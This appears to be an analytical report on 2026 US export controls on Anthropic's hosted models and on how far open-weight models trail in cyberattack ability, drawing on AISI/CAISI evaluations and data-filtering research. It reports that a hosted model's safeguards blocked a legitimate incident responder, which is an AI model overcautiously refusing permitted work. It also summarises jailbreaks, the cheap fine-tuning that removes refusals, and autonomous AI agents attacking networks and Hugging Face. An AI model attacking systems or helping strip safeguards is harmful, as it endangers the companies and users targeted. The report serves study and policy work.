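The government kept a role in choosing customers after Sol's release. On 17 July CNBC reported that companies now needed government approval to join Project Glasswing or Daybreak, OpenAI's similar programme. According to *The White House is now deciding who gets access* (Constantin, 2026), the White House called participation voluntary, but CNBC's sources disagreed. Companies also have more reason to comply with a voluntary request when an order could follow. At a House hearing that month, Jeffrey Kessler, head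 of the Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), discussed companies that might not follow the voluntary review in the president's June executive order. He said they now knew the bureau had "tools at our disposal" to limit their models (S&P Global, 2026).

Government approval changes how tiered access works. Anthropic now publishes the evidence that applicants to its own verification programme must supply, but neither the June letters nor OpenAI's announcement set out criteria that an excluded hospital or bank could try to meet. In *Gatekeeping the Frontier*, the British defence think tank RUSI asks who sets the tiers, on what published criteria, and how those excluded can challenge the decision. Lori Trahan, a Democratic member of Congress, objected more bluntly in AsiaOne's *OpenAI and Anthropic limit new AI models to Trump-approved customers* (2026): "No law. No process.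 No oversight."

### Is using a hosted model an export?

BIS administers the Export Administration Regulations, which cover software and technical information as well as physical goods. It can send a company an "is informed" letter, which imposes a licence requirement immediately and without public consultation. BIS had used such letters to block sales of advanced chips to China. *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI* (Rozenshtein, 2026) describes the June order as the first use of export controls to restrict access to an AI model.

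The regulations treat the "release" of controlled technology or source code to a foreigner inside the United States as an export to that person's home country, which lawyers call a deemed export. To apply this rule to a French student in Boston who asks Fable 5 a question, the Commerce Department has to show that answering the student released the model.

Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* argues that treating access to the model as an export is a considerable stretch, because a student using it never sees its weights, architecture or source code. BIS explained in a 2016 rule that potential access to technology is not a release, and it has treated cloud computing as a service outside the regulations. Rozenshtein adds that the House of Representatives passed a bill in January 2026 to extend export law to foreigners' remote use of controlled technology, because existing law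 had not traditionally covered it.

One possible government reply is that a foreign rival with access could distil the model. The Harvard Law Review essay compares this to reconstructing source code from object code, the form of a program that a computer runs. An expert can do this with much effort, yet the regulations exclude object code from deemed exports. If the possibility of reconstruction does not make sharing object code a release, it is hard to see why the possibility of distillation should make giving access to a model one.

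The other reply is that an individual answer could be an export even if ordinary use of the model is not. The regulations cover information necessary to develop or use controlled items, which may include tools for cyberattacks, so an exploit that a model writes for a foreign user could qualify. But Lutnick restricted all use of the models, including for recipes and homework. Rozenshtein concludes that the department would have to justify so broad a ban as a precaution, by arguing that Anthropic's safeguards could not reliably block the dangerous answers. The legal argument then depends on the same disputed facts about the jailbreak.

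The legal provisions the department cited raised further doubts. Lutnick cited a rule on military intelligence users from specific countries, including Russia, China and Venezuela, but restricted foreign nationals from every country. He also cited a law on emerging technologies. Four House members from both parties asked whether the department had followed that law's interagency and public notice process (Office of Rep. Liccardo, *Recent Application of Export Administration Regulations*, 2026). Kessler later testified that other agencies had not reviewed the order and that the law did not require them to.

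No court settled the question. Legion LegalTech, an American legal technology company, sued the government on 23 June, saying that losing the models had done "immediate, irreparable, and existential" harm to its business, according to The Next Web's *Legion LegalTech sues US over Anthropic Fable 5 and Mythos 5 shutdown* (2026). It dropped the case after access returned, according to Spencer Fane's *Diana Lyn Curtis Shutzer Comments on AI Export Controls in Law360* (2026). The department could therefore rely on the same legal theory again.

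### Why the rules treat published weights differently

The export regulations exempt technology and software that the owner has published for anyone to obtain and pass on. Model weights that anyone may download and share fit this exemption well. The exemption reflects the First Amendment's protection of access to information.

The government kept this distinction when it first tried to control model weights. The Biden administration's AI Diffusion Rule added the weights of some advanced models to the control list, but Just Security notes that it covered only closed models. The Trump administration announced in May 2025 that it was rescinding the rule, which had never been enforced, but didn't formally rescind it until November 2026. In June 2026 the department acted through a letter to one company instead of using the rule.

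The Harvard Law Review essay suggests that Anthropic could have claimed the exemption too, because it had made Fable 5 so widely available. This is awkward for the government, because if access counts as a release, Anthropic had already released Fable 5 to the general public, and if it doesn't, there was no export. The exemption still fits a hosted model imperfectly, since users cannot copy the model or pass it on. It would help even less with Mythos 5, which only selected partners could use.

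A licence requirement is also harder to apply to published weights. It works by stopping a transfer, and once copies are on computers around the world, no single company controls further transfers. Many leading open-weight models come from Chinese developers, who do not export them from the United States. Just Security argues that controls on open models would be porous and could weaken American influence.

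As a result, the order could cut foreign users off from Fable 5 but not from Kimi K2.7, the open-weight model that, in Anthropic's comparison, found the same flaws. The four House members asked Lutnick whether unrestricted models, including open-weight ones, had the capability that worried him. If those models did, the order prevented little of the misuse that prompted it.

### What export controls can still reach

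Khawam thinks controls can still work at "chokepoints", which are easiest to find before publication. The weights of an unpublished model are the clearest target, because the file is itself the technology and sending it abroad is plainly an export. Using this control to stop an American developer from publishing would be harder, since published weights fall outside the regulations. Vagle (2026), in *A First Amendment Approach to Regulating AI Model Weights*, considers it unclear whether weights are speech but recommends that any licensing scheme include First Amendment protections. A control on weights would also affect foreign staff at American laboratories, some of whom might be needed to repair a model's safeguards.

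Chips are physical goods, so the government can control them without deciding whether using a model is an export. In November 2026 the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) extended its chip controls to cloud computing. Its *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026) requires a licence to send advanced chips to overseas data centres that rent out large amounts of computing power to companies based in China, Macau or other countries under US arms embargoes. Because the requirement applies to the chips, BIS did not have to argue that renting computing power is itself an export.

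The rule also requires licences for advanced chips going to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil, where BIS sees a higher risk that buyers will divert them. Companies headquartered in the US are exempt if the exporter files reports, according to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026).

These controls may slow the training of future open-weight models, but they do not remove existing ones. *Will the New Export Controls Shake the Foundations* (Graylin and Rosenwasser, 2026) argues that chip controls have failed because the gap between Chinese and American models narrowed during three years of restrictions. The narrowing is evidence against a strong effect, but it doesn't show how close Chinese developers would have come with unlimited access to American chips.

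### The security case and the objections

The best argument for the June orders is that Fable 5's underlying model was much better at hacking than the open-weight models of the time, and only safeguards kept the public from using those abilities. Once somebody had bypassed the safeguards, officials could not be sure how much further an attacker might get, and they could not take back any exploit the model had already written. A short shutdown limited that risk. David Sacks, the former White House AI adviser, said that the jailbreak enabled the "operability of a cyber weapon" and that the government acted only after Anthropic refused to fix the problem or withdraw the model. Loveless (2026), in *Two Export-Control Readings of the Fable 5 Suspension*, adds that export controls have always covered intangible technology and that frontier models are the kind of dual-use capability these controls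 exist to govern.

Many security specialists rejected the factual basis for this argument. More than 80 executives and experts signed an open letter asking the government to lift the restrictions. Alex Stamos, a former chief security officer of Facebook, reviewed an analysis of Amazon's research and said almost nobody in the industry believed the facts supported the order. Kessler told Congress that the government had assessed the risks itself and named CAISI as the body responsible for such work. However, according to Anthropic, CAISI's researchers thought highly of Fable 5's safeguards before the order. Anthropic's account is hard to reconcile with Kessler's unless the department had other evidence.

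Banning foreigners was also a poor response to a jailbreak, because under the order an American criminal could have kept using Fable 5 while a bank in Canada lost access. Graylin and Rosenwasser object that as many as 70 percent of the laboratories' technical staff were born abroad, so the order shut most of their engineers out of the models. This overstates the effect, since many people born abroad are citizens or permanent residents, whom the order did not cover.

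Anthropic's earlier conflict with the administration made the government's motives harder to judge. The Pentagon had blacklisted the company after it refused to let the military use its models for domestic surveillance and fully autonomous weapons, and Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth publicly celebrated the June order. Rozenshtein noted reports that the government had no plans to impose similar controls on other models with comparable hacking abilities. The limits on GPT-5.6 Sol two weeks later weaken the claim that officials singled out Anthropic, although OpenAI could negotiate before its launch, while Anthropic lost models customers were already using.

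The Atlantic Council's *The Fable 5 shutdown and the troubling precedent it sets* (2026) objects that the United States has no clear, public process for restricting a private company's model, and calls for one that would bind future administrations. Kessler expected the government to write more rules for frontier releases but told Congress that more regulation does not necessarily improve national security.

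*Why Washington's AI Export Control Couldn't Hold* (Foreign Policy In Focus, 2026) treats the government's reversal as evidence that the restriction was hard to sustain while comparable capabilities were available elsewhere. The existence of open-weight models may have contributed to the reversal, but the government also obtained a new classifier and several commitments from Anthropic before lifting the controls, and it had expected from the start that the shutdown might last only weeks.

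### The political risk of relying on a hosted model

The government cut off hundreds of millions of people from a model within hours by sending one letter to Anthropic. This is strong evidence that governments can control hosted models. The control was crude, though, because Anthropic could exclude foreigners only by excluding everyone. If it had verified its users' nationality, Americans could have kept their access. Such checks would also make it easier for a government to cut off foreign users in future, because doing so would no longer disrupt American businesses.

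Other developers quickly used the shutdown in their marketing. On 13 June the Chinese developer Z.ai released GLM-5.2, an open-weight model, and advertised that businesses in any country could download and run it on their own hardware. Sakana, a Japanese AI company, promoted its Fugu Ultra model as free from the risk of export controls. Graylin and Rosenwasser describe these releases as responses to the order. The advertising probably was a response, but Z.ai must have started developing GLM-5.2 before the order.

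RUSI points out that even allied users learned from the order that they could lose a frontier model overnight. It expects some countries to rely more on open-weight models or to build their own. In Britain, a group that includes the defence company BAE Systems announced plans for a "fully sovereign" frontier model. Several projects to build sovereign models were under way before June, so the order can explain only part of their appeal.

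People who download a model are safer from this kind of shutdown, but they still need computers to run it. A company that rents processors abroad can lose access to them if its government or its supplier has a dispute with the US government, and the November rule exposes some Chinese companies to this risk.

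## How far open-weight models trail in hacking ability

To measure a lag, an evaluator tests an open-weight model, finds the earliest hosted model with the same score, and counts the time between their release dates. If an open-weight model from June scores as high as a hosted model from February, it trails by four months. The evaluator has to choose the test, decide how close two scores must be to count as equal, and decide which date counts as the release, since some developers sell access to a model for a week or two before they publish its weights.

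### AISI's July 2026 study

In July 2026 AISI compared two Chinese open-weight models, GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4-Pro, with older hosted models. It used a set of short tasks and several cyber ranges, which are simulated computer networks for testing whether a model can carry out a whole attack.

Each of the 70 short tasks tests a single skill, such as attacking a website, breaking encryption or working out what a compiled program does. AISI grades the tasks by the experience a person would need. Eighteen suit someone with a technical background but little knowledge of security, 25 an apprentice, 19 a practitioner and eight an expert with at least ten years' experience. Each model had five attempts at every task, with up to 2.5 million tokens (the word fragments a language model reads and writes) per attempt.

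GLM-5.2 did about as well at all four levels of difficulty as Anthropic's Opus 4.6 and OpenAI's GPT-5.3-Codex, the best hosted models of four months earlier. AISI rated DeepSeek's V4-Pro level with Opus 4.5, which was five months older. Anthropic co-founder Jack Clark rated it lower in *Import AI 465* (Clark, 2026), somewhere between Opus 4.5 and GPT-5, which would put its lag at five to about eight months.

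The main cyber range, "The Last Ones", imitates a company network of about 20 machines. A model starts with access to the network and has to complete a 32-step attack that AISI estimates would take a human expert 20 hours. According to TechInformed, the attack begins with reconnaissance, moves on to stealing passwords and moving between machines, and ends with copying out the company's data, and the later steps take longer and need more specialist knowledge. A model that reaches step 16 has therefore done much less than half the work. AISI ran each model ten times, with a limit of 100 million tokens per run, and averaged the number of steps completed.

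GLM-5.2 kept pace with Opus 4.6 up to step 11 and then stalled. On average, it got as far as Opus 4.5, which was almost seven months older. V4-Pro did worse than Sonnet 4.5, a hosted model that was seven months older and had not been among the best at hacking even at release.

AISI's headline figure of 4 to 7 months comes from GLM-5.2's results on the two kinds of test, so it is not a margin of error. DeepSeek's result on the cyber range implies a lag of more than seven months. AISI gives the ranges less weight because it has only a few of them. It also cannot tell whether a model that stalls lacks the skill for the next step or has the skill but loses track of a long task.

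The lag had been 6 to 10 months for open-weight models from January to September 2025. That figure comes from AISI's internal tests, so it is harder for outsiders to confirm that the lag has narrowed than to check the July result.

### The price of an attempt

The open-weight models were also cheaper to run. At the developers' advertised prices, a full 100-million-token run on the range cost about $85 with Opus 4.5 or Opus 4.6, $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with V4-Pro. On the short tasks that both models in a pair solved every time, Opus 4.6 cost $15.17 per task, compared with $6.12 for GLM-5.2, and Opus 4.5 cost $12.50, compared with $0.28 for V4-Pro. AISI ran the open-weight models through other companies, so its actual costs may have differed.

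An attacker could make about 70 long runs with V4-Pro for the price of one with Opus. The extra runs make up for V4-Pro's weakness only on tasks it sometimes solves, not on tasks where it always stalls at the same step.

### Kimi K3 and the writing of exploits

Moonshot AI, another Chinese developer, released Kimi K3 as a hosted service on 16 July and planned to publish the weights by 27 July. AISI and its American counterpart, CAISI, jointly tested the model in the meantime.

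ExploitBench, a benchmark from Carnegie Mellon University, tests models on 41 known flaws in V8, the part of the Chrome browser that runs JavaScript. For each flaw, a model receives a vulnerable copy of V8 and the patch that repairs it, and tries to build the most powerful exploit it can. It earns partial credit for progress, such as making the program crash. The highest achievement is arbitrary code execution, which lets an attacker run any program on the victim's machine.

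On a test of 41 software flaws, Kimi K3 scored 32 percent and GLM-5.2 scored 24 percent, according to *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026). The leading American models averaged 76.2 percent, Shen reported in *China’s Kimi K3 well behind US rivals in cyberattack ability, study shows* (2026). Kimi K3 did not achieve arbitrary code execution on any of the flaws, while the leading American models achieved it on an average of 20. Because the scores include partial credit, they understate how far Kimi K3 trails its rivals for an attacker who needs full control of a machine.

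Small differences in score on this benchmark mean little. Two weeks earlier, CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai’s GLM-5.2* (2026) had given the model a score of 21.4 percent on the same 41 flaws, so changes in test conditions may be enough to move a model's score by two or three points.

UK AISI and CAISI found that Kimi K3 reached step 17 on average on The Last Ones, compared with step 11 for GLM-5.2 and step 28.5 for the leading American models. Kimi K3 completed the entire attack in one of its ten runs, while the two best hosted models had done so in six and seven out of ten. AISI and CAISI concluded that Kimi K3 could attack a small, weakly defended company network without human help once somebody had given it a way in.

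Irregular, a security company that tests AI models, got similar results from a copy of Kimi K3 run on its own machines. *Assessing Kimi K3 Against Offensive Security Benchmarks* reports that Kimi K3 was the first open-weight model to complete a scenario in Irregular's set of multi-stage attacks. No publicly tested model had completed any of these scenarios at the end of 2025, and hosted models began to do so in early 2026, which suggests that open-weight models trail by roughly half a year. Kimi K3 failed at a harder set of tasks that involves finding flaws in real software. Irregular attributed the remaining gap mostly to reliability over long tasks, since the model already had much of the basic knowledge.

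By October, Z.ai's newer GLM-5.3 had completed three of Irregular's 13 multi-stage scenarios at least once, according to AsiaOne's *Chinese AI model carries out complex cyberattacks in controlled tests, researchers say* (2026). That was the best result Irregular had seen from an open-weight model, but the leading hosted models still did better.

### Estimates from combined scores

A single benchmark may happen to suit one model, so some evaluators combine several. CAISI uses item response theory, a method from educational testing that jointly estimates the difficulty of every task and the ability of every model. As with chess ratings, an extra 400 points multiplies a model's odds of solving a task by ten. If one model has an even chance of solving a task, a model rated 400 points higher has about a 91 percent chance. CAISI rated GLM-5.2 level with Opus 4.6 in hacking ability, and AISI found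 the same on its short tasks.

The research group Epoch AI has its own index of hacking ability. *Open-weight models trail closed models in cyber capabilities by 6–7 months* (Lee and Barry, 2026) uses it to compare GLM-5.3, the best open-weight model in October, with earlier hosted models. GLM-5.3 scored 160. Among hosted models, GPT-5.4 scored 157 in March, GPT-5.5 scored 162 in April, and the two leaders in October scored 171 (Mantell and Stewart, 2026, *The Epoch Brief*). The best hosted models therefore passed GLM-5.3's level between March and April. Mantell and Stewart warn that some of these scores are based on only a few tests.

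Epoch AI appears to have counted back from October, when it published the comparison, but GLM-5.3's weights had been public since about early September. Counting back from then gives a lag of five to six months. This shorter figure measures how long a hosted model's abilities took to become freely available, while Epoch AI's longer one measures how old the best freely available abilities were in October.

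Another approach measures the length of the tasks a model can complete. Researchers, with help from ten security professionals, estimated how long a person would need for each of 291 tasks, then found the task length at which a model succeeds half the time. That length was 3.2 hours for the best models, according to a summary of the work by Clark on the site 4o4-ai. GLM-5, an earlier Z.ai model, trailed the best hosted models by 5.7 months on this measure.

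By some estimates, open-weight models trail by less in general ability than in hacking. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* lists an average lag of four months for the first part of 2026, and Raschka (2026), in *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*, put Moonshot's newest model 93 days behind in December. These figures suggest that open-weight developers find hacking harder to match than other skills. CAISI's results for GLM-5.2 suggest the opposite. Its hacking ability matched that of a hosted model from four months earlier, but its overall ability matched that of one from six months earlier. Which lag is longer seems to depend on the tests and the model.

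### Kimi K3.1 Pro matches Mythos 5

In July, AISI cautioned that it could not predict from its figures whether open-weight models would repeat the large jump in hacking ability that Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 made in April. Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro did so in the autumn. Moonshot released the model on 24 October, after reducing its ability to write exploits, and published the weights in November. On 8 December, AISI's *Kimi K3.1 Pro performs comparably to Claude Mythos 5* (2026) reported that the model matched Mythos 5, Anthropic's restricted model from June, on three new cyber ranges, all with better security than The Last Ones.

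*Open-Weight Kimi K3.1 Pro Matches Claude Mythos 5 in UK Cyber Tests* (Faisal, 2026) gives the fullest account of the individual runs. In the range called Doing Life, the model starts inside a small company network with antivirus software on every machine and has to complete 23 steps. Kimi K3.1 Pro finished in three of ten attempts and Mythos 5 in two. In a harder version, the model starts outside the network with no password, and the only obvious way in is a vulnerable website. Kimi K3.1 Pro finished once in ten attempts, and Mythos 5 got no further than step 21.

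Ten attempts are too few to show which model is better. A model that succeeds in three of ten could plausibly have a true success rate anywhere from about 7 to 65 percent, and for two of ten the range is about 3 to 56 percent. The results are consistent with the models being equal or with one being twice as good as the other.

Each successful run with Kimi K3.1 Pro cost about $42, but an attacker also pays for failed runs. If those cost the same as successful ones, one completed attack costs about $140 on Doing Life and $420 on the harder version. Failed runs may cost more, because a model that gets stuck can keep using tokens until it reaches its limit.

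Anthropic released Mythos 5 on 9 June, and Kimi K3.1 Pro became available through Moonshot's service 137 days later, or about four and a half months. People could not yet run Kimi privately or alter it because Moonshot had not released the weights. Moonshot promised them by 4 November (Maier, 2026, *Kimi K3.1 Pro*). If it released them on that date, they came 148 days after Mythos 5, or just under five months.

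This calculation may understate the lag because it assumes that Mythos 5 was the first hosted model to reach that level. If Mythos Preview, which Anthropic announced on 7 April, would have done equally well on the new ranges, the lag to 4 November was 211 days, or almost seven months.

| Evaluator | Open-weight model | Kind of test | Hosted model at the same level | Lag |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AISI, July | GLM-5.2 | 70 short tasks | Opus 4.6 | About 4 months |
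| AISI, July | GLM-5.2 | Cyber ranges | Opus 4.5 | Just under 7 months |
| AISI, July | DeepSeek V4-Pro | 70 short tasks | Opus 4.5 | 5 months |
| CAISI, July | GLM-5.2 | Combined benchmarks | Opus 4.6 | About 4 months |
| Lee and Barry, October | GLM-5.3 | Combined benchmarks | Between GPT-5.4 and GPT-5.5 | 6 to 7 months |
| AISI, December | Kimi K3.1 Pro | Three new cyber ranges | Mythos 5 | 4½ months to the service, about 5 to the weights |

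AISI concluded that the gap had stayed roughly the same while open-weight models had become more capable. A five-month lag now gives the public access to much more dangerous abilities than it did in 2025, because hosted models improved so much in the spring.

The best hosted models have also improved. Neither Kimi K3.1 Pro nor Mythos 5 completed the third range, Zero Energy, in 12 attempts each. The range has no planted attack route, and a security review had found no way in. A week earlier, AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) had reported that both OpenAI models succeeded in every completed run. AISI expects open-weight models to reach this level during 2027.

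### Ability in a test and harm outside it

AISI and CAISI tested the hosted models with classifiers and similar safeguards switched off. This is the right way to compare underlying ability, but it does not show what an ordinary user can do, because the public gets Fable 5 with its classifiers on. Kimi K3.1 Pro refused none of AISI's tasks, so it was the more useful hacking tool for someone who could not get past Fable 5's classifiers, although it trailed by five months in the tests.

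The tests may also underestimate open-weight models. AISI thought its July results were probably slightly low because it had made no special effort to get the best performance from the models. In December it used Kimi K3.1 Pro as Moonshot supplied it, whereas an attacker with the weights could fine-tune the model for hacking. CAISI did not test altered models, but its results for GLM-5.2 suggest that attackers often would not need to alter one. The model refused most of 30 openly malicious requests, but it never refused to write an exploit on ten ExploitBench tasks, which have no stated criminal purpose.

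Other simplifications make all the models look more dangerous than they would be in practice. Nobody defended the simulated networks, and models were not penalized for setting off alarms. The two Doing Life ranges contained a planted route to success. These conditions were the same for both models in each comparison, so they probably affect the lag less than estimates of real damage. Still, a careless model might do as well as a careful one on such a range but much worse against a company with an alert security team.

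An open-weight model that later matches a closed model's score may do a different amount of harm. Defenders may have used the delay to repair many of the flaws it can find, but no host monitors private copies or bans their users. In The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn’t*, Clem Delangue, the chief executive of Hugging Face, a website that distributes open-weight models, says that a system that defeats one attack can defeat millions. Henry Papadatos, of the safety organisation SaferAI, calls this overstated. He argues that developers should not make dangerous abilities openly available, and that attackers move faster than defenders, since a hospital cannot adapt within a week as a ransomware gang can.

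**Some attacks do not need the newest abilities.** Firefox's developers publish the source code of a security fix before the update reaches users, so anyone can study the fix and work out what was wrong. Ament, Edelman and colleagues (2026), in *AI can turn security fixes into working exploits*, gave such fixes to GLM-5.3, which produced working exploits for six Firefox releases for roughly $1,000 each. A victim only had to visit a web page for the attacker to be able to copy files from the victim's computer. Restricting Mythos 5 does not prevent this attack, but faster updates would help by shortening the time in which the exploit works.

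### Biology

There is much less evidence on how far open-weight models trail in biology. AISI's July study covered only hacking, and AISI warned against drawing conclusions from it about other abilities. No one has established a similar estimate for biological weapons, for example that an open-weight model can guide laboratory work as well as a hosted model from six months earlier.

CAISI tested how GLM-5.2 responds to sensitive biological questions. The model answered more of them than the American models did, and in more detail, but it answered fewer than other Chinese models did. CAISI did not check whether the answers were correct, so a wrong answer could count as a safeguard failure without helping anyone make a weapon.

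GLM-5.2 came close to Mythos Preview on general science, scoring 91.4 percent on a set of graduate-level questions in biology, chemistry and physics, compared with 92.9 percent. The best models now score near the maximum on this test, so it no longer distinguishes well between them. The test is also multiple-choice, so it measures little of the practical skill needed to grow or alter a virus.

### Attacks with open-weight models

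Unit 42, the research team of the security company Palo Alto Networks, reported the best-documented attack involving an open-weight model. A Chinese-speaking hacker connected a DeepSeek model to Hermes Agent, a free program that lets a model carry out tasks by itself, and gave it instructions through Telegram. The agent searched for recently published flaws, chose the most promising ones and tried to break into systems in Asia (Poireault, 2026, *Chinese Hacker Uses DeepSeek AI to Orchestrate Vulnerability Exploits*).

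The agent tried to exploit three flaws but failed each time because of how the target had set up its logins. Working by hand, the hacker stole data through a flaw in Citrix networking equipment and ran commands on another system, but did not gain full control of any intended target. Unit 42 still thought the agent had made the campaign much faster and larger.

This case shows that attackers use open-weight models, but not that publishing the weights made the attack possible. Poireault does not say whether the hacker ran DeepSeek privately or used a hosted version. The hacker also set up several other Chinese models and briefly tried coding tools from Anthropic and OpenAI.

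Other reports provide weaker evidence. The OECD's *Chinese Hackers Double Cyberattacks Using DeepSeek AI* (2026) attributes a more than twofold increase in attacks to DeepSeek, but it is an AI-generated summary and also mentions attackers' use of ChatGPT and Claude Code. In June a security consultant told Axios that people on Russian-language hacking forums were discussing how easily they could jailbreak GLM-5.2 (*China's new open-source model accelerates AI hacking threat*, 2026). That is evidence of interest, which may or may not have led to attacks.

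The small number of confirmed cases is only modest evidence that misuse is rare, because nobody monitors private copies. Unit 42 discovered the DeepSeek campaign because the agent accidentally opened the hacker's files to the internet. A more careful attacker might have left no sign that a model was involved, let alone which one.

In July an autonomous AI agent attacked Hugging Face, and the company's security team tried to investigate with a leading American hosted model. The model's safeguards blocked the work, according to Fortune (2026), so the team used the open-weight model GLM-5.2 instead. Hugging Face said that hosted models "cannot distinguish an incident responder from an attacker". This case supports the claim that strict safeguards push legitimate users towards open-weight models, although a verified account might have solved the problem.

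Nathan Lambert, an AI researcher who supports open models, argued in early October that the danger had been exaggerated. He said that GLM-5.3 was about as good at hacking as Mythos Preview, and that more than a month after GLM-5.3's weights were released, there was little public evidence of new harm. He concluded that the world would have been "more or less fine" if the weights of Mythos had leaked in April. GLM-5.3 scores slightly lower than Mythos Preview on Epoch AI's index, so the two may not have been quite equal.

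Later that month, developers disclosed so many critical flaws in widely used software that people began to call the month "Black October". In *Was I wrong about open models & cyber risks?*, Lambert (2026) largely kept to his position but admitted to being nervous about it. He pointed out that an exploit is only one part of an attack. Someone with the Firefox exploit still has to get victims to visit the right page. A rise in disclosures can also mean that defenders are finding and repairing more flaws. The number of disclosures does not establish how much attackers gained from GLM-5.3, because it does not show who found the flaws first or which model they used.

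## Kimi K3.1 Pro and safeguards built into published weights

After publishing a model's weights, a developer can no longer monitor private copies or withdraw them, so any lasting safeguard has to be part of the weights. A developer can train the model to refuse dangerous requests, keep dangerous material out of its training data, train it to resist later modification, or leave an ability out of the published version. Before Moonshot published Kimi K3.1 Pro in November 2026, it removed hacking material from the training data and measured how much this reduced the model's hacking ability.

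### What Moonshot removed

Moonshot AI's *Kimi K3.1 Pro Tech Blog* describes the model as Kimi K3 with much more post-training, the later stage in which a model practises tasks and learns from its scores. As post-training increased, the model became steadily better at finding and exploiting software flaws. According to Maier, Moonshot traced the improvement to security material in the general training data and security exercises among the practice tasks. The ability came with broad training in programming rather than from an attempt to build a hacking model.

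For the open release, Moonshot removed the security data from both places and kept the general coding tasks. It then ran an internal test on recently disclosed flaws in real software, such as the Linux kernel. The model received the source code, the compiled program and a short hint, and had three attempts to achieve arbitrary code execution with the software's usual protections on.

The published model solved 81.0 percent of the tasks, compared with 90.5 percent for a build trained without the removal. *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills* (Constantin, 2026) also reports scores on the same test of 33.3 percent for Kimi K3 and 85.7 percent for V4.1-Flash, an open model from DeepSeek. The removal doubled the share of tasks the model failed but cancelled only about a sixth of the improvement since Kimi K3.

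The removal put the published model below V4.1-Flash, which the unfiltered build had beaten. This fits Moonshot's stated aim of not publishing weights that would "extend the absolute frontier of cyber capability" (quoted in AsiaOne, *Moonshot curbs hacking ability in new Kimi model as fears grow*, 2026). Moonshot also said K3.1 Pro remained behind hosted models that had been public for at least three months. This comparison is a form of marginal-risk test whose baseline rises each time the hosted models improve.

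Moonshot has not published the test, so outsiders cannot repeat it. Because the test includes hints, it is a better measure of the model's ability to exploit flaws than of its ability to find them. Most importantly, Moonshot reported no result after further fine-tuning. Anyone with the weights can train the model on security exercises again, starting from strong programming skills and a success rate of 81 percent. The lost 9.5 points may be easy to regain, but nobody can say how much training that would take without an experiment.

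OpenAI ran an experiment of this kind before it published its gpt-oss models in 2025. *Can open-weight models ever be safe?*, by Petropoulos, Özcan and Reddel, reports that OpenAI fine-tuned gpt-oss for malicious tasks, concluded that it was no more dangerous than existing models, and released it. They object that the existing models used for comparison keep changing and that nobody outside OpenAI oversaw the decision. Still, the method tests the model an attacker could make from the weights, which is the one that matters for safety.

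AISI later found that K3.1 Pro matched Mythos 5 on three cyber ranges, which shows that the published model kept enough skill to carry out whole attacks. The removal may still have had an effect, because AISI did not compare the published model with Moonshot's unfiltered build.

### Trained refusals

A developer can train a model to decline harmful requests, but the model keeps the knowledge it would need to comply. *Deep Ignorance* (O'Brien, Casper and colleagues, 2025) quotes earlier research finding that fine-tuning usually adds only a thin "wrapper" over a model's existing abilities. A little more training can therefore restore a suppressed ability.

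Refusals often fail even when nobody has changed the weights. *Security Stress Test* (Struppek, McIntyre and Pelrine, 2026), a study of DeepSeek V4-Pro for the safety organisation FAR.AI, found that attackers with little skill could get past the model's safeguards 98 to 100 percent of the time in every area tested, including cyberattacks, terrorism and biological weapons.

SaferAI evaluated GLM-5.2 on offensive hacking tasks and on biology tasks with both beneficial and harmful uses. The Next Web reports that the model refused none of them. Claude Opus 4.7, a hosted model only a few months ahead in ability, refused so consistently that SaferAI could not finish the hacking test.

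CAISI, by contrast, found that GLM-5.2 refused most openly malicious requests. Both findings can be true if the model refuses mainly when the user states a criminal purpose, which an attacker can leave out. CAISI also cautions that its tests covered only attacks through prompts, not what people can do to a model on their own computers.

Yong and colleagues evaluated Kimi K2.5, an earlier Moonshot model, in April 2026. Nexairi Mentis' *What is model distillation and why does it matter for AI safety?* summarises their results. Kimi K2.5 refused fewer requests about chemical, biological, nuclear and similar weapons than GPT-5.2 and Claude Opus 4.5 did. The team then removed its safeguards with $500 of fine-tuning, and the altered model appeared to keep nearly all of its abilities.

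Most attackers do not have to do this work themselves. Petropoulos and colleagues report that Hugging Face hosts thousands of copies of open-weight models that people have deliberately modified to remove refusals, including hundreds of copies of gpt-oss.

Hosted models have similar weaknesses, but their hosts can patch them. The Next Web reports that researchers at FAR.AI found several hundred universal jailbreaks that worked on xAI's Grok 4.5 and Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro. Refusals in published weights may still stop a casual user who runs the original version and gives up after one attempt.

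### Filtering the training data

*Deep Ignorance* describes the data-filtering experiment by EleutherAI, AISI and the University of Oxford. The team trained several models from scratch, each with 6.9 billion weights, on 550 billion tokens of text. Some models learned from all the text and others from filtered versions.

The filter first searched each document for a list of terms common in papers on dangerous biology, such as "pathogen". Documents with at least two of these terms went to a small classifier, which decided whether to keep them. Filtering used less than 1 percent of the computing power needed for training. In the strictest version, the team skipped the classifier and dropped every document that the word list caught, about 8 percent of the main training set.

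The team then tested the models on WMDP-Bio, a public benchmark of biology knowledge that is related to weapons but harmless in itself. When the test did not show the possible answers side by side, the filtered models did no better than guessing. Their general knowledge was about as good as the unfiltered model's.

The team imitated an attacker by fine-tuning the models on 305 million tokens of relevant scientific text over 10,000 training steps. The filtered models showed substantial resistance throughout, whereas earlier defences, which developers add after training, had failed within a few hundred steps. Fine-tuning on ordinary Wikipedia text quickly undid a post-training defence that the team had added for comparison, but it did not restore the knowledge missing from the filtered models.

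O'Brien and colleagues acknowledge that 305 million tokens is not very much. The attack took about 17 hours on two graphics processors, so an attacker could train for longer. They think good training data would be harder to get. The WMDP datasets and tests cost more than $200,000 to make, and a collection of truly dangerous material would require rarer expertise. This obstacle is much smaller for a state weapons programme, which may already have the experts and the documents.

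The filtered models could also use information they had not learned if it was supplied to them. The team wrote 1,000 questions that a non-expert could answer easily with the summary of a particular biology paper, but not without it, and the filtered models did well when given the summary. A second defence, "circuit breaking", scrambles a model's internal processing of chosen topics, and it stopped the models from using the summaries. But no defence worked when the models were both fine-tuned and given the text. O'Brien and colleagues note that if the information is easy to find, a person could look it up without a model, so the model adds little risk.

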